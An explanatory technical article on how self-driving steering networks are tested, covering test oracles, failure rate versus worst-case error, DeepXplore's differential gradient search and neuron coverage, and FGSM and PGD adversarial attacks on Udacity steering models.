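# Finding steering failures by gradient search and by searching scene parameters

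## Steering networks, test oracles, and typical versus worst-case failure

A steering network is a neural network that takes an image from a car's camera and returns a steering angle. It computes the angle using many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Engineers have no written rule they could read to learn when the car will turn the wrong way, so they run the network on images and look for bad answers. They can't try every possible image, so they search. One family of methods starts from a photograph and uses the network's derivatives to find pixel changes that cause steering errors. The other varies features of the scene that a driver could name, such as the height of the sun, the thickness of fog or the position of a parked car, and uses a program to turn each description into an image.

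Gradient search and scene-parameter search both find steering failures easily. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) shows a network that steers left on a photograph of a road but steers right, into the guard rail, on a slightly darker copy. It is harder to say how worrying such a failure is, because a search built to find bad cases will turn up rare failures as well as common ones.

### How a network learns to steer

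The best-known early design is Nvidia's DAVE-2, which Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) describe in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. While a person drove, three cameras behind the windscreen filmed the road and a tap on the car's internal data network recorded the steering. Each training example pairs one image with 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn in metres. The inverse is convenient because r is infinite when the car drives straight, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left turns (negative) and right turns (positive).

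In each training step, the network computes a number for an image, and the procedure squares the difference between that number and the driver's. It then uses backpropagation, the standard method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error, to adjust the weights so that the average squared difference falls. Training repeats this step many times. DAVE-2 is a small network with nine layers and about 250,000 weights. Five of the layers are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the image. By the end of March 2016, the team had about 72 hours of driving to train on.

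A network trained only on good driving does not learn to recover from its own small mistakes, because a competent driver supplies few images of a car halfway out of its lane. The Nvidia team therefore treated images from the left and right cameras as if they came from the centre camera of a car that had drifted, and warped them to imitate further shifts and rotations. They labelled each of these images with the steering that would bring the car back to its proper place within two seconds.

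Many researchers outside Nvidia trained their networks on recordings from Udacity, an online-education company. According to *Deep Steering* (2017), Udacity started an open-source self-driving project in 2016, and its second public challenge was to predict the steering angle from camera images. By 2018, *Learning to Steer by Mimicking Features from Heterogeneous Auxiliary Networks* (2018) called the data a standard benchmark. In *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles*, Valiente, Zaman and colleagues (2019) count five trips with 1,694 seconds (about 28 minutes) of driving and 33,808 images from the centre camera. Other papers give larger totals. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction* (2022), for instance, has 101,397 training frames, but it also counts images from the left and right cameras. Valiente and colleagues list the weather as sunny and overcast. If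 that list is complete, a test that adds fog or rain to these images exposes the network to conditions absent from its training data.

The units of the Udacity labels are unclear. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built the testing tool DeepTest, give the car's maximum steering angle as 25 degrees in either direction and describe the labels as angles divided by 25, which puts them between -1 and 1. Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019), in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, give the same definition but report labels from -2.05 to 1.9. On that scale, -2.05 would be an angle of about 51 degrees, about twice the supposed maximum.

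Valiente and colleagues instead read the labels as the angle of the steering wheel in radians, which fits better. A short driving log that the GitHub user olivercameron (2016) posted in October of the challenge year has nine steering values, all of which convert from radians to exact multiples of 0.1 degrees. The largest is 111.8 degrees, which is ordinary for a steering wheel but impossible for the front wheels. This is good evidence but not proof, because the log doesn't include a unit or any mention of Udacity. The range from -1 to 1 may have come from Udacity's driving simulator, which uses that range, as the data in *Algorithms of Real-Time Navigation and Control of Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (2022) show. The choice changes the meaning of every published error. An error of 0.1 is 2.5 degrees at the front wheels on the first reading, but on the second it is 5.7 degrees at the steering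 wheel, which moves the front wheels of an ordinary car by less than half a degree.

One example of a steering network's normal error comes from Valiente and colleagues, who trained their own version of DAVE-2 on the Udacity images. Its root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared difference from the driver's angle) was 0.098 on held-out images. A program that always answered "straight ahead" would score about 0.27, because the labels in Chernikova and colleagues have a mean close to zero and a standard deviation of about 0.27. About 70% of those labels are within 0.15 of zero, so the average mostly measures steering on nearly straight road.

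The early testing work ran on models of this generation. DeepXplore tested DAVE-2 networks, DeepTest tested three high-placed entries from the Udacity challenge, and Chernikova and colleagues attacked one of those entries and a variant of DAVE-2. Newer designs have since replaced these networks. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that by mid-2020 Nvidia's system output three-dimensional paths instead of a steering angle. It produced one path for each of seven manoeuvres, such as staying in lane or taking an exit, and a separate controller followed the chosen path. Later end-to-end driving models generally output a planned path as well.

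### No single correct angle

Every test needs a test oracle, the rule that decides whether an output is wrong. The oracle is trivial for a program that sorts names, but machine learning rarely has such a clear one. In *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018) find the same problem in training code, where nobody can say in advance which weights are right.

Steering outputs are hard to judge because, as Tian and colleagues conclude, an image usually has no single correct steering angle. A car can take a bend slightly wide or slightly tight without harm. DAVE-2's labels for shifted images also depend on a design choice. They are set to return the car to the lane centre in two seconds, and if the designers had allowed three, every one of those labels would have called for gentler steering. Human drivers don't provide a fixed standard either. In the PilotNet recordings,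 their distance from the lane centre typically varied with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, and Bojarski and colleagues eventually replaced the drivers' paths with the lane's centre line as the training target.

In place of a true oracle, testers use a reference value y and a tolerance τ (tau), and call an output wrong when it differs from y by more than τ. The usual substitutes differ in where y comes from.

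With human labels, y is the angle the driver chose when the image was recorded. This is the most direct comparison, but it works only for images that someone recorded while driving or has labelled. A search produces thousands of new images, and Pei and colleagues consider labelling them by hand prohibitively expensive.

Differential testing runs several models on the same image and uses another model's output as y. If one network steers left where the rest steer right, at least one network is probably wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. It also misses any error that all the models share, and models trained on the same half-hour of driving can easily share errors.

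A metamorphic relation specifies how a network's output for an input should relate to its output for a transformed version of that input, such as "fog should not change the steering angle much". Here y is the network's own output on the seed image, the unmodified image, so the test needs no label or second model. But it detects only inconsistency, so a network that steers towards the ditch both in clear weather and in fog still satisfies the relation. The relation also has to be true for the transformation used. Tian and colleagues give the example of an image rotated by 30 degrees, where the correct angle depends on what the rotated image contains.

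The same output can pass some of the three oracles and fail another. Suppose the driver steered at 0.00, a network outputs 0.20 in clear weather and 0.21 in fog, and a second network outputs 0.22 in the same fog. With a tolerance of 0.10, the first network's foggy output fails the comparison with the human label because it differs by 0.21. It passes the other two oracles because it differs by only 0.01 from both the second network's output and the first network's own clear-weather output.

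The tester must also choose the tolerance τ, since the images don't determine the right value. A tight tolerance counts harmless variation as failure, and a loose one lets real errors pass. The number of failures therefore depends on the choice of y and τ.

### Failure rate and worst-case error

Some notation makes the rest easier to state. Let x be an image and f the steering network, so that f(x) is the steering angle it returns. Let θ (theta) be the scene parameters, the list of numbers that describes a scene: sun angle, fog density, position of the parked car. The renderer R is the program that turns them into a picture, x = R(θ). The error on an image is

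e(x) = |f(x) − y|

and the failure condition is e(x) > τ. In a closed-loop test, where the network's steering moves the car and so determines the next image, the condition is usually something physical instead, such as the car leaving its lane.

Two quantities answer the question of how bad a network is. The failure rate is the probability of failure when one draws scenes from a stated distribution D:

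failure rate = Pr( e(R(θ)) > τ ), with θ drawn from D.

The worst-case error is the largest error over a stated set Θ of allowed scenes:

worst-case error = max e(R(θ)), over all θ in Θ.

The failure rate depends on how probable each scene is, while the worst-case error depends only on which scenes are allowed, so a rare allowed scene counts as much as a common one. Both definitions also apply to images that no renderer made, with a distribution over x replacing D and a set of x replacing Θ.

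The table gives one network's steering errors, in radians of steering-wheel angle, on one stretch of road at ten fog levels, and the share of driving time at each level. The errors and shares are invented.

| Fog level | Share of driving time | Steering error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (clear) | 70.0% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 10.0% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 6.0% | 0.02 |
| 4 | 4.0% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 0.03 |
| 6 | 2.5% | 0.02 |
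| 7 | 2.0% | 0.03 |
| 8 | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.5% | 0.45 |
| 10 (densest) | 0.5% | 0.05 |

With a tolerance of 0.10, the network fails only at level 9. Its failure rate is 0.5% and its average error is 0.015, less than one degree at the steering wheel. Its worst-case error is 0.45, or nearly 26 degrees. Weighting the ten levels equally raises the same network's failure rate to 10% but leaves its worst-case error at 0.45.

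A second network with an error of 0.11 at every level would have a failure rate of 100% and a worst-case error of 0.11. The first network has a far lower failure rate but a far higher worst-case error, so deciding which is safer to ride with requires judging how errors of 0.11 and 0.45 affect a car.

Training lowers the average error over the recordings, but the average can be low even when the error on a rare case is very large. Random testing can also miss rare cases. A tester who draws fog levels in the proportions of the table needs about 600 images for a 95% chance of including level 9. A search may reach level 9 in a few dozen steps, but the error it finds there, 0.45, gives no information about how often level 9 occurs, which is 0.5% of the time. The true maximum may also be higher than 0.45, since fog density is continuous and the error could be larger somewhere between levels 8 and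 9. Finding a bad case proves that the worst-case error is at least that large, but failing to find one is very weak evidence that none exists.

### Small changes to pixels

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has made by changing a seed image slightly, in a way that should not alter the right answer, so that the model gets it wrong. "Slightly" usually means within a norm ball, the set of all images x whose distance from the seed image x₀ is at most some ε (epsilon):

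‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any one value. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, the size Chernikova and colleagues use, has 49,152 values, each between 0 and 1. An L2 distance of 1 can come from changing every value by 0.0045, about one step on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary digital picture, or from changing a single value from 0 to 1. The L∞ distance is 0.0045 in the first case and 1 in the second.

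Keeping the change small also avoids the oracle problem. If a person cannot see the difference between two images, the reference angle for one should also work for the other, which amounts to a metamorphic relation with a very cautious transformation. Pei and colleagues object that the tester must then either stay within invisible changes or go back to checking images by hand. Fog falls outside a small ball around the seed image because it changes most pixels by a large amount. Most of the images inside the ball are the seed plus a faint speckle that no weather or lighting would produce. The ball shares little with the set of images that a renderer can make from Θ except, at best, the seed image itself, so a worst-case error over one is not a worst-case error over the other.

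The gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓf(x), makes it possible to search the ball efficiently. It has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the steering angle changes as that value rises. The calculation is similar to the one used in training, except that it differentiates with respect to the image while holding the weights fixed. The gradient also shows how an invisible change to the image can have a visible effect on steering. If its entries have an average absolute value of 0.002, and each of the 49,152 pixel values moves by 1/255 in the direction that raises the angle, the angle shifts by about 49,152 × 0.002 ÷ 255, or 0.39. This is nearly four times the tolerance in the fog example.

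Computing that gradient exactly requires white-box access, meaning the tester has the network's weights and can read its internal values. With black-box access, the tester can only submit images and read the steering angles. Developers have white-box access to their own networks, and Chernikova and colleagues grant it to their attacker as the strongest case. The steering angle depends on the scene parameters θ through f(R(θ)), so by the chain rule, computing its gradient with respect to θ also requires the derivative of every pixel with respect to θ, which an ordinary renderer does not supply.

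## DeepXplore: gradient ascent on several steering models at once

A gradient shows how to change an image to move the steering angle, but not whether the new angle is wrong. DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues' testing tool, therefore uses differential testing, which compares several networks that do the same job. It follows their gradients to search for an image on which one network's output differs from the others'. Pei and colleagues tested it on fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks: recognising handwritten digits, classifying photographs, detecting malicious PDF files, detecting malicious Android apps, and steering. It found differing outputs in every group.

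Pei and colleagues trained three variants of the DAVE-2 steering network on 101,396 Udacity images and tested them on another 5,614. DAVE-orig copies Nvidia's design. DAVE-norminit drops one normalisation layer and normalises the initial weights. DAVE-dropout has fewer layers and uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. The reported accuracies of 99.91%, 99.94% and 99.96% sound better than they are because "accuracy" here means one minus the mean squared error. If the labels have the spread that Chernikova and colleagues measured, a program that always answered "straight ahead" would score about 93%.

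### The search step by step

Pei and colleagues wrote their algorithm for classifiers, which are networks that assign an image a probability for each of several classes, such as "car" and "face". Let F_k(x)[c] be the probability that network k assigns to class c for image x.

1. Take a seed image x that all the networks put in the same class, c.
2. Pick one of the networks at random and call it network j.
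3. Compute a disagreement score, which rises when the other networks become more confident in c and when network j becomes less confident in it.
4. Pick a neuron that no test image has activated so far, multiply its output by a weight λ₂ (lambda) and add the result to the score.
5. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to the pixels, and alter the gradient so that the coming step respects a constraint, such as "change only the lighting".
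6. Move the image along the altered gradient: x becomes x + s × gradient, where s is the step size.
7. If network j now puts the image in a different class from the others, save the image, record which neurons it activated and move on to the next seed. Otherwise go back to step 3.

The disagreement score is equation 2 of the paper, in which a second weight, λ₁, sets how much network j counts against the rest:

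obj₁(x) = Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c]

Adding the neuron's output, f_n(x), gives equation 3:

obj_joint(x) = Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

Suppose three networks give "car" probabilities of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.88, the last is network j, and λ₁ is 1. Then obj₁ is 0.94. If the probabilities change to 0.85, 0.80 and 0.40 after a few steps, obj₁ rises to 1.25, even though the other two networks have also lost some confidence. A larger λ₁ puts more weight on lowering network j's confidence and less on maintaining the others' confidence.

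Pei and colleagues call this joint optimisation because they use one gradient to increase both disagreement between the models and neuron coverage. They expect a search for coverage alone to miss many errors, and a search for disagreement alone to keep finding the same error in slightly different images. The program stops when its test images have activated a chosen share of the neurons.

Gradient ascent searches locally from the seed and may never reach a disagreement that lies in another direction. The published algorithm has no stopping condition for such a seed, so a real run needs a step limit. Pei and colleagues set it at 1,000 in one of their experiments.

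### When two steering angles disagree

A steering network outputs a single angle instead of class probabilities, so the natural adaptation is to replace F_k(x)[c] with that angle. The search then pushes network j's angle in one direction and the other networks' angles in the opposite direction.

The stopping rule in step 7 is harder to adapt because it needs a tolerance, and Pei and colleagues do not state one. Their accuracy figures correspond to root mean squared errors of 0.02 to 0.03, so if the networks' errors are independent, two networks typically differ by 0.03 to 0.04 on an ordinary photograph. A tolerance of 0.01 would therefore flag most of the seeds before the search changed any pixels, while a tolerance of 0.2 would require a difference at least five times the usual one.

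A rule could also count the networks as disagreeing only when they steer in opposite directions. It would then count outputs of −0.01 and 0.01 as a disagreement, although both are nearly straight ahead, but not 0.1 and 0.5.

### Three permitted changes to an image

Without constraints, following the gradient would change every pixel by a different amount and produce speckle. Pei and colleagues restrict the changes in three ways, each imitating something that could happen to a camera.

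The lighting constraint makes the whole image brighter or darker by changing every pixel value by the same amount. The average of the gradient's entries determines whether that amount is added or subtracted.

Another constraint limits changes to one small rectangle, to imitate something blocking part of the lens. The rectangle can go anywhere in the image, and gradient ascent can change the pixels inside it freely, so the result may be a patterned patch, closer to a sticker an attacker designed than to a leaf on the windscreen. The gradient only gives changes to pixel values, so the tester needs another way to choose the rectangle's position.

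The last constraint imitates dirt with many tiny square patches. At each step the program selects a patch and averages the gradient inside it. If the average is positive, which would brighten the patch, the program does not change the patch. Over many steps, dark specks build up in several places.

DeepXplore's constraints reflect the needs of gradient search as well as road conditions. *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems*, a 2017 blog post from Foretellix, which makes verification tools for automated driving, objects that the constraints allow only small changes to existing pictures, so the search cannot produce a scene such as driving on the left. In replies included in the post, DeepXplore's authors agreed that the constraints were inflexible and explained that they had chosen them because gradients can guide them efficiently. They knew of other changes, such as rotating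 the image or replacing one model of car with another, but could only have applied those at random.

### The lighting search has one parameter

Under the lighting constraint, the search reduces to something much simpler than equation 3 suggests. Every image it can reach has the form

x(b) = x₀ + b · 1

where x₀ is the seed, 1 is an image whose entries are all equal to one, and b is a single number, the shift in brightness. By the chain rule, the rate at which the objective changes with b is the sum of the gradient's entries:

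d obj / db = Σᵢ ∂obj / ∂xᵢ = N × mean(G)

where G is the gradient and N the number of its entries. The program uses only the sign of mean(G), to choose between brighter and darker. Tens of thousands of numbers go into each gradient and one bit comes out.

The lighting search already varies a scene parameter. Brightness is θ, and the renderer adds b to every pixel, so the derivative of each pixel with respect to b is exactly 1. Gradient search and scene-parameter search coincide in this case, and the main practical difference is that one could try every value of b.

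Pei and colleagues used a step of 10 on pixel values that run from 0 to 255, which gives 51 possible images with shifts from −250 to +250, including the unmodified seed. At the ends of this range, the picture is almost entirely black or white. Running three networks on all 51 images takes 153 forward passes. Fewer images remain if the tester rejects any shift that would push a pixel outside the permitted range.

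The scan takes little compute. Pei and colleagues report that a graphics card needs 120 milliseconds to compute a prediction and a gradient on VGG-16, an image classifier far larger than DAVE-2. At that speed, the scan would take about 18 seconds for one seed and ten hours for 2,000. The small steering networks should need a fraction of that time.

The scan also produces the full curve of each network's steering angle against brightness, showing every interval in which the networks disagree, whereas the gradient search stops at the first disagreement. The gradient search can also miss a disagreement altogether. If the objective peaks between two neighbouring brightness levels, the sign of the gradient can flip at each step and send the image back and forth between them, while the networks disagree at a much darker level that the search never visits. In a later, shorter version of their paper,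 Pei and colleagues mention that follow-up work developed exhaustive black-box tests for various common transformations.

Gradients help more with the rectangle. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels has 300 colour values, and trying every combination of just two settings for each would require 2³⁰⁰ images. That is far too many to scan, whereas the gradient gives a direction in which to move all 300 values at once.

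The timings also raise doubt about how much the gradient helps in the steering tests. Pei and colleagues varied the step size from 0.01 to 100 and measured the average time to the first disagreement. It ranged from 1.06 to 9.3 seconds for the photograph classifiers, but only from 0.50 to 0.55 seconds for the steering networks. At a step size of 0.01, brightening an image by 10 takes a thousand steps, while at 100 the image turns black or white in three. If the program changed the pixels as the paper describes, the nearly constant timings suggest that it needed very few steps at any step size, perhaps because the networks already almost disagreed on some seeds.

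### What the driving counts measure

For each steering network, Pei and colleagues randomly chose 2,000 test images as seeds and ran the search with the lighting constraint, λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.1 and a step size of 10. They report 1,720 disagreements for DAVE-orig, 1,866 for DAVE-norminit and 1,930 for DAVE-dropout. They ran the searches on a laptop with a graphics card, and finding the first disagreement took about half a second.

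Divided by 2,000, the counts are 86%, 93% and 96.5%. These look like failure rates, and they would be terrible ones, but the search keeps at most one image per seed and chooses the brightness itself. The percentages estimate

Pr( the networks disagree on x₀ + b for some allowed b )

with the seed x₀ drawn from the test images. A failure rate would be

Pr( the networks disagree on x₀ + b )

with both the seed and the brightness shift drawn from a stated distribution. The two can differ enormously. Suppose that on every seed the networks disagree at exactly one of the 51 brightness levels. A perfect search then succeeds on 100% of the seeds, but a tester who picks levels evenly at random sees a disagreement only 2% of the time. If the bad level is so dark that real cameras produce it in one frame out of 10,000, the failure rate is 0.01%.

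The same reasoning puts bounds on DAVE-orig's result. If the search missed nothing, the networks initially agreed on all the seeds, and all 51 brightness levels are equally likely, then a count of 1,720 is consistent with any failure rate from 1.7%, if each of those seeds has one bad level, to 84%, if each has fifty. A realistic distribution of brightness widens the range further. The count does show that the agreement between these networks was fragile, since disagreements lie within reach of most ordinary road photographs, but it doesn't show how often a driver would encounter one.

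The count also depends on how the search is set up. *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (2020) reran DeepXplore on the same three steering networks and got a success rate of 36.6% with the lighting constraint, less than half the original figures. The rate was 92.7% with one rectangle and 7.0% with the small dark patches. The lower rate for lighting could come from different seeds, a lower step limit or a stricter tolerance. The high rate for the rectangle makes sense because the search controls hundreds of values there and only one under the lighting constraint.

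That comparison also included DAEGEN, the paper's own method, which compares networks too but needs only their outputs. It succeeded in every case, so access to the weights gave no advantage in finding disagreements in these tests.

### Neuron coverage

The remaining part of equation 3, λ₂ · f_n(x), rests on an analogy with ordinary software. Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs, because a test cannot expose a bug in a line that it never runs. This is useless for a neural network, whose few lines of code all run on any image. The learned behaviour is in the weights. Pei and colleagues therefore count neurons. For a set of test inputs T and a network with neurons N, neuron coverage is

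NCov(T) = |{ n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T }| / |N|

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x and t is a threshold.

The published formula has "for all x" in place of "for some x", which must be a slip. In the experiments, Pei and colleagues count a neuron as covered if it exceeds the threshold on at least one input, and later papers define the measure that way too. Under "for all", adding a test could never raise coverage. If one image activates neurons 1 and 2 of a four-neuron network and another activates neurons 2 and 3, together they cover 75% of the network under "for some" but only 25% under "for all".

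Pei and colleagues count 1,560 neurons in DAVE-orig, evidently treating each convolutional filter as one neuron even though it produces a value at many positions in the image. The design that Bojarski and colleagues published has 236 convolutional filters and 1,324 neurons in fully connected layers, where each neuron receives the output of the whole previous layer, and these add up to 1,560. Pei and colleagues report that DeepXplore reached 100% coverage of the steering networks in 10 to 12 seconds from 12 seeds, but they left out the fully connected layers, which contain 85% of the neurons in DAVE-orig, because some neurons there are very hard to activate.

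Pei and colleagues present several results in favour of neuron coverage. Ten random road photographs ran 100% of the code in the steering networks but activated only 2.5% to 3.9% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75. This shows that code coverage is uninformative, but any measure that varied between test sets would pass the same comparison. Stronger evidence comes from a 268-neuron network, in which two images of different handwritten digits shared about 46 active neurons on average, while two images of the same digit shared about 74. Neuron coverage therefore reflects some differences in what a network is processing. DeepXplore's images also covered about 34% more neurons than random test images and 33% more than standard adversarial examples, as expected given that its search objective includes coverage.

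A better test is to compare results with and without the coverage term. Pei and colleagues did this for handwritten digits, running 2,000 seeds without the term (λ₂ = 0) and again with it (λ₂ = 1). They ran this comparison three times. They measured the "diversity" of the resulting images by the average L1 distance between each image and its seed, where L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

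| Run | Distance without the term | Distance with it | Coverage without | Coverage with | Disagreements without | Disagreements with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 | 283.3 | 69.4% | 70.6% | 871 | 776 |
| 2 | 194.6 | 253.2 | 66.7% | 67.8% | 789 | 680 |
| 3 | 170.8 | 182.7 | 68.9% | 70.2% | 734 | 658 |

The coverage term raised the distance by 7% to 30% and coverage by just over one percentage point, but it reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues consider this worthwhile, because a search can easily inflate the number of disagreements with tiny variations on one image. They conclude that even a small rise in coverage makes the tests noticeably more diverse.

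A larger L1 distance is weak evidence that the disagreements have more varied causes. Except for some example pictures, Pei and colleagues used only the lighting constraint in their image experiments, which changes every pixel by the same amount. Until pixels reach black or white, the L1 distance is therefore the number of pixels times the size of the brightness shift. A larger distance means that the search changed the brightness more before the networks disagreed, as one would expect when a second objective sometimes pushes the brightness in the opposite direction.

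In the steering tests, the coverage term could influence the search even less. The program uses only the sign of the average gradient, so the term can change a step only by switching it from brighter to darker or the reverse. With λ₂ at 0.1, this happens only if the neuron's average gradient is at least ten times as large as that of the disagreement score and has the opposite sign.

Coverage is worth maximising only if it is linked to errors, and one result in the paper counts against a close link. The full set of PDF test files activates 100% of the neurons in the PDF networks, so by this measure the testing is already complete. Starting from 2,000 of those files, DeepXplore still found 1,103, 789 and 1,253 disagreements for the three networks.

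Foretellix argues that this is to be expected because coverage of an implementation cannot reveal what the implementation lacks. If no training image shows a car driving on the left, the network may have no neuron that responds to the situation, and ordinary images can activate every neuron it does have. Pei and colleagues agreed that full coverage does not guarantee finding all possible bugs, and they were considering extending coverage to paths, which are chains of neurons that become active together. The Foretellix reviewer thought this might help somewhat but would still measure only the implementation. He preferred to add a list of situations that the tests must include, such as an unprotected left turn in the rain.

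Other researchers adopted neuron coverage and refined how it is measured. Tian and colleagues used it in *DeepTest* (2017) to guide their choice of image transformations. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes several finer measures that followed. K-multisection coverage divides the range of each neuron's output on the training data into k sections and counts how many of them the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts outputs outside that range, and top-k coverage counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) adds measures for pairs of neurons in adjacent layers, such as whether a sign change in one neuron alone changes the sign of the other.

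These measures are harder to satisfy than a single threshold, which helps when plain coverage reaches 100% too easily. They still measure only activity inside the network, not whether its answer was right. Boundary coverage could even reward bizarre images, since an input unlike any training example is likely to push a neuron outside its usual range.

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding in its title, where robustness means a network's ability to keep giving correct outputs when its inputs change slightly. If the correlation is that weak, a developer cannot take high coverage as a sign that a network will withstand such changes. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still starts from the analogy with program code, in which running more statements improves the chance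 of finding a fault, and distinguishes coverage of a neuron's main range from coverage of its boundaries. The analogy is weakest when a steering error comes from an unusual combination of neurons. Earlier tests may have activated each of those neurons separately without revealing the error, whereas a faulty line of code is a single place that a test either reaches or misses.

There is little reason to credit the coverage term for DeepXplore's steering results, because the comparison with and without the term was run on images of digits, and the steering searches could have found their disagreements by changing the brightness alone.

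### Errors that a comparison misses

Pei and colleagues think errors shared by all the networks are a minor problem in practice, because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. But their own steering networks are not very independent, since all three derive from one Nvidia design and were trained on the same recordings.

Foretellix also points out that an adversarial example made for one network often fools others, in which case comparing a few networks would catch little. The DeepXplore team replied that in their experiments some of these inputs did carry over to other networks but many did not, and that differential testing aims to find the ones that don't. Equation 2 serves this aim by rewarding an image for keeping the other networks at their original answer, which steers the search away from errors that the networks share. Attacks on a single network can find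 these shared errors, but they need another source for the right answer.

When the networks disagree, any of them may be wrong. Network j is the obvious one to suspect because the search tries to change its output, but the search alters the image for all the networks and may have caused the others to err. Sometimes none of them is wrong, as when a car at a fork may go left or right. Foretellix expects sorting real errors from harmless differences to be a long manual process.

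Pei and colleagues avoided the manual work by giving 100 of DeepXplore's digit images the label that most of the networks chose. They then added the images to the training set and retrained. Average accuracy rose by 1 to 3% more than with the same number of random or adversarial images, which suggests that the majority was usually right about digits. They did not repeat the experiment with steering. Steering angles are continuous, so a vote would need a different rule, and the steering networks share their training data.

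The oracle works best when the tester already knows which network to trust. Pei and colleagues trained one digit-recognition network on clean data and another on the same data with 30% of the nines relabelled as ones. They searched for images that the clean network classified as nines and the other classified as ones, then looked for the most similar training images. This identified 95.6% of the wrongly labelled examples.

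The search is also less effective when the networks are very similar. Pei and colleagues compared a small digit-recognition network with variants of itself and counted the steps to the first disagreement, averaged over 100 seeds. When the variant's training set differed by 10,000 of the 60,000 images, the search took 257 steps. It took 616 steps when 100 images differed, and it found no disagreement in 1,000 steps when one image differed. Changes to the architecture made disagreements much easier to find. The search took 70 steps with one additional filter per layer and 19 with four.

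The number of disagreements DeepXplore finds depends on how different the networks are as well as on how often they are wrong, and its counts for steering do not separate these two effects. If a developer compares this month's steering network with last month's, the search can find almost no disagreements even when both networks are bad, because they are so similar. Two sound networks that are built differently may disagree on many harmless details.

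## Gradient attacks on a single steering model

An attack on a single network has no second network to supply the reference angle y. It uses either the angle the human driver chose for the seed image or the network's own output on the seed, f(x₀). The search then looks for

max |f(x) − y|, over all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

which is the worst-case error with a norm ball as the set of allowed images. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, state this objective for networks that output a number, with f(x₀) as the reference.

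Which image counts as worst depends on whether the output is compared with the driver's angle or with the network's output on the seed. Suppose the driver steered at 0.00 and the network outputs 0.10 on the seed. Moving the output to 0.30 or to −0.10 changes it by 0.20 in both cases, but the error against the driver's angle is 0.30 in the first case and 0.10 in the second.

### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient at the seed and takes one step. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) gives the general formula, which adds ε times the sign of the loss gradient to the image. For a steering network, the tester can skip the loss and pick a direction d, +1 for right or −1 for left:

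x′ = x₀ + ε · d · sign(∇ₓf(x₀))

Every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε, up or down. If f were linear within an L∞ distance of ε from the seed, no other image in that range would change the angle more. But steering networks are not linear, so a pixel change that raises the angle near the seed may lower it further away.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

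xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · d · sign(∇ₓf(xₜ)) ]

Here α is the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel value more than ε from the seed back to that limit and keeps values in the valid range for an image. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel can reach the limit in four steps. Further steps revise the pixels whose gradient has changed sign.

The squared-error loss (f(x) − y)² has gradient 2(f(x) − y)∇ₓf(x). If y = f(x₀), this gradient is zero at the seed and neither method moves, so the tester has to specify a direction or start from a random point in the ball. If y is the driver's angle, the gradient pushes the output further in the direction of its existing error, even if a larger error is possible in the other direction. Running the search once in each direction avoids both problems.

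### Attacks on the Udacity networks

Chernikova and colleagues did not fix ε. For each seed they looked for a change σ (sigma) to the image that minimises

‖σ‖₂ − c · (f(x₀ + σ) − y)²

where y is the driver's angle and c sets how much a larger error is worth compared with a smaller change. They ran this attack on 100 images with c = 100, against a Udacity challenge entry called Epoch. The changes were tiny. The median L2 distance was 0.05, which is 0.0002 per pixel value if spread evenly. That is about a seventeenth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, so saving the picture in an ordinary format would round it away.

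The attack multiplied the squared error by a median factor of 2.43, which means the error itself grew by 56%. The largest factor, 69, overstates the effect. The paper gives 0.014 as the largest squared error after the attack, which corresponds to an error of 0.12, so the image with the factor of 69 must have started with an error below 0.015.

One caption in the paper contradicts that maximum by giving an attacked image a squared error of 0.05. The caption's other numbers are more consistent with 0.014. The attack moved the network's output from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees. The squared error before the attack was 0.0016, which is an error of one degree on the paper's scale. If the driver's angle was −5.25 degrees, the attack raised the error to three degrees, which is a squared error of 0.0144.

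Chernikova and colleagues also retrained the networks to choose between left, straight and right, and tried 600 times to force a particular wrong answer. All the attempts on Epoch succeeded within an L2 distance of 0.82. All the attempts on their variant of DAVE-2 also succeeded, but required distances of up to 121. Two images of this size can be at most 222 apart if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a distance of 121 means a typical change of more than half the full brightness range. The "100% success" on that network is therefore weak evidence that small changes can fool it.

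Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, tried five attacks on Epoch, DAVE-2 and a steering version of VGG16. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the output by more than 0.3 from its value on the seed. If both papers use the same units, none of Chernikova and colleagues' 100 steering attacks would have met that standard. Their steering errors were at most 0.045 before the attack and 0.12 after it, so the output can't have moved by more than about 0.17.

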